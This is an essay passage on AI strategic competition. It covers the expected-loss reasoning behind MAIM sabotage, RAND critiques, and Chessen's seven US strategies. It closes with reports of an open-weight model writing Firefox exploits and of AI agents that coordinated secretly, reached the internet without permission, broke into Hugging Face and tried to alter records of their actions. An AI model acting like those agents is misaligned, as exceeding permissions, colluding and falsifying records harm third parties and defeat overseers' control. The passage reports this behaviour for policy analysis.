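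Whether an attack seems worthwhile depends heavily on what the rival believes. Suppose the rival rates the loss from being dominated at 100 and the loss from a war at 60. Sabotage would stop the leader 80% of the time, but it would also lead to war 20% of the time. If the rival thinks the leader has a 30% chance of achieving dominance, waiting has an expected loss of 30. Sabotage has an expected loss of 18, made up of 12 from the risk of war and 6 from the chance that it fails and the leader dominates anyway, so the rival attacks. If the rival puts the chance of dominance at 10%, the expected loss is 10 from waiting and 14 from sabotage, so it waits. The calculation uses the rival's estimate rather than the leader's actual chance of dominating the world, so a false belief that the leader might dominate could start a war as easily as a true one.

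Such beliefs are hard to correct with measurements. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had been months behind on tests all year, yet people kept saying China was catching up or might win. Chinese officials presumably have their own fears about American models they cannot see.

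This worries critics of MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, argues that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States. They want to make American AI harder to disrupt, so that rivals would gain less by attacking it. Developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry inspired their approach. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger adds that governments acting on expectations about the future become unpredictable and easy to misunderstand. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects threats of preventive war and instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

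The two approaches conflict over whether data centres should be vulnerable. MAIM works only if rivals can still damage them, while Frelinger and Mueller want them to survive an attack. To choose between the two, a government needs some view on whether a decisive advantage is possible. If it is, protecting the leader's data centres could remove the last check on the leader, but if it is not, leaving them exposed invites a war to prevent an advantage no one could gain.

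Both sides may have more room to cooperate if they also fear the technology, because a state has less to gain from winning the race if it thinks winning might kill its own people. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. When Root adds the shared risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues the wrong goals, the two countries can have reason to cooperate on preventing the technology's spread.

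### Planning without knowing the answer

RAND's Matt Chessen argues that the United States should not yet bet on any single view of how this will turn out. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), he compares seven possible strategies and finds that each one relies on assumptions that nobody has been able to confirm. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises them:

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
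|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress everyone else's |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with other countries, including China, sharing computers and control |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally through voluntary commitments, gradual releases and reports of incidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above agreed limits, with checks on compliance |
| Deterrence | Stop its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy such work abroad |
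| Continuity of society | Build protected, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to produce safe AI |

The best choice for the United States depends partly on whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Seeking dominance might make sense if the country could gain such an advantage and keep it, but if AI spreads too easily, no country can use it to dictate terms to the world. The choice also depends on how soon AI's dangers outweigh its benefits, whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably, whether countries can agree on restraint, and whether technology controls can hold back a rival.

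Chessen's "Freedom of Action" strategy would spend money now on measures useful in many of these cases. The government would fund AI safety and develop ways to monitor AI projects at home and abroad, which it would need both to verify a treaty and to detect a rival's breakthrough. It would also modernise its security agencies and prepare emergency plans with companies and the public. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

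Keeping options open is sensible when the evidence is this uncertain, but it carries risks. China might see American preparations for a possible bid for dominance as the bid itself, and respond by attacking or speeding up its own programme. The decision also can't be put off forever. Chessen warns that committing too late can rule out choices, just as committing too early can. A treaty that takes two years to negotiate, for example, would come too late if talks began at the start of a six-month takeoff.

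### Catastrophe without a winner

Sotala's notion of a major strategic advantage implies that a catastrophe could happen without anyone achieving a decisive one. Much of the danger comes from failed attempts at dominance. Even if a strike destroyed 99% of an opponent's nuclear weapons, two warheads that got through could kill hundreds of thousands of people. A state could also start a nuclear war by bombing a rival's data centres because it wrongly expected that rival to conquer it.

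Weaker actors can do serious harm too. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Wide access to AI makes it harder for one actor to dominate, but it also gives more people dangerous tools.

An AI also would not have to be a superintelligence to escape its operators' control. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. These agents were far from able to take over the world, but agents that behaved the same way and had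 access to a power grid or a biological laboratory could be dangerous without that ability.
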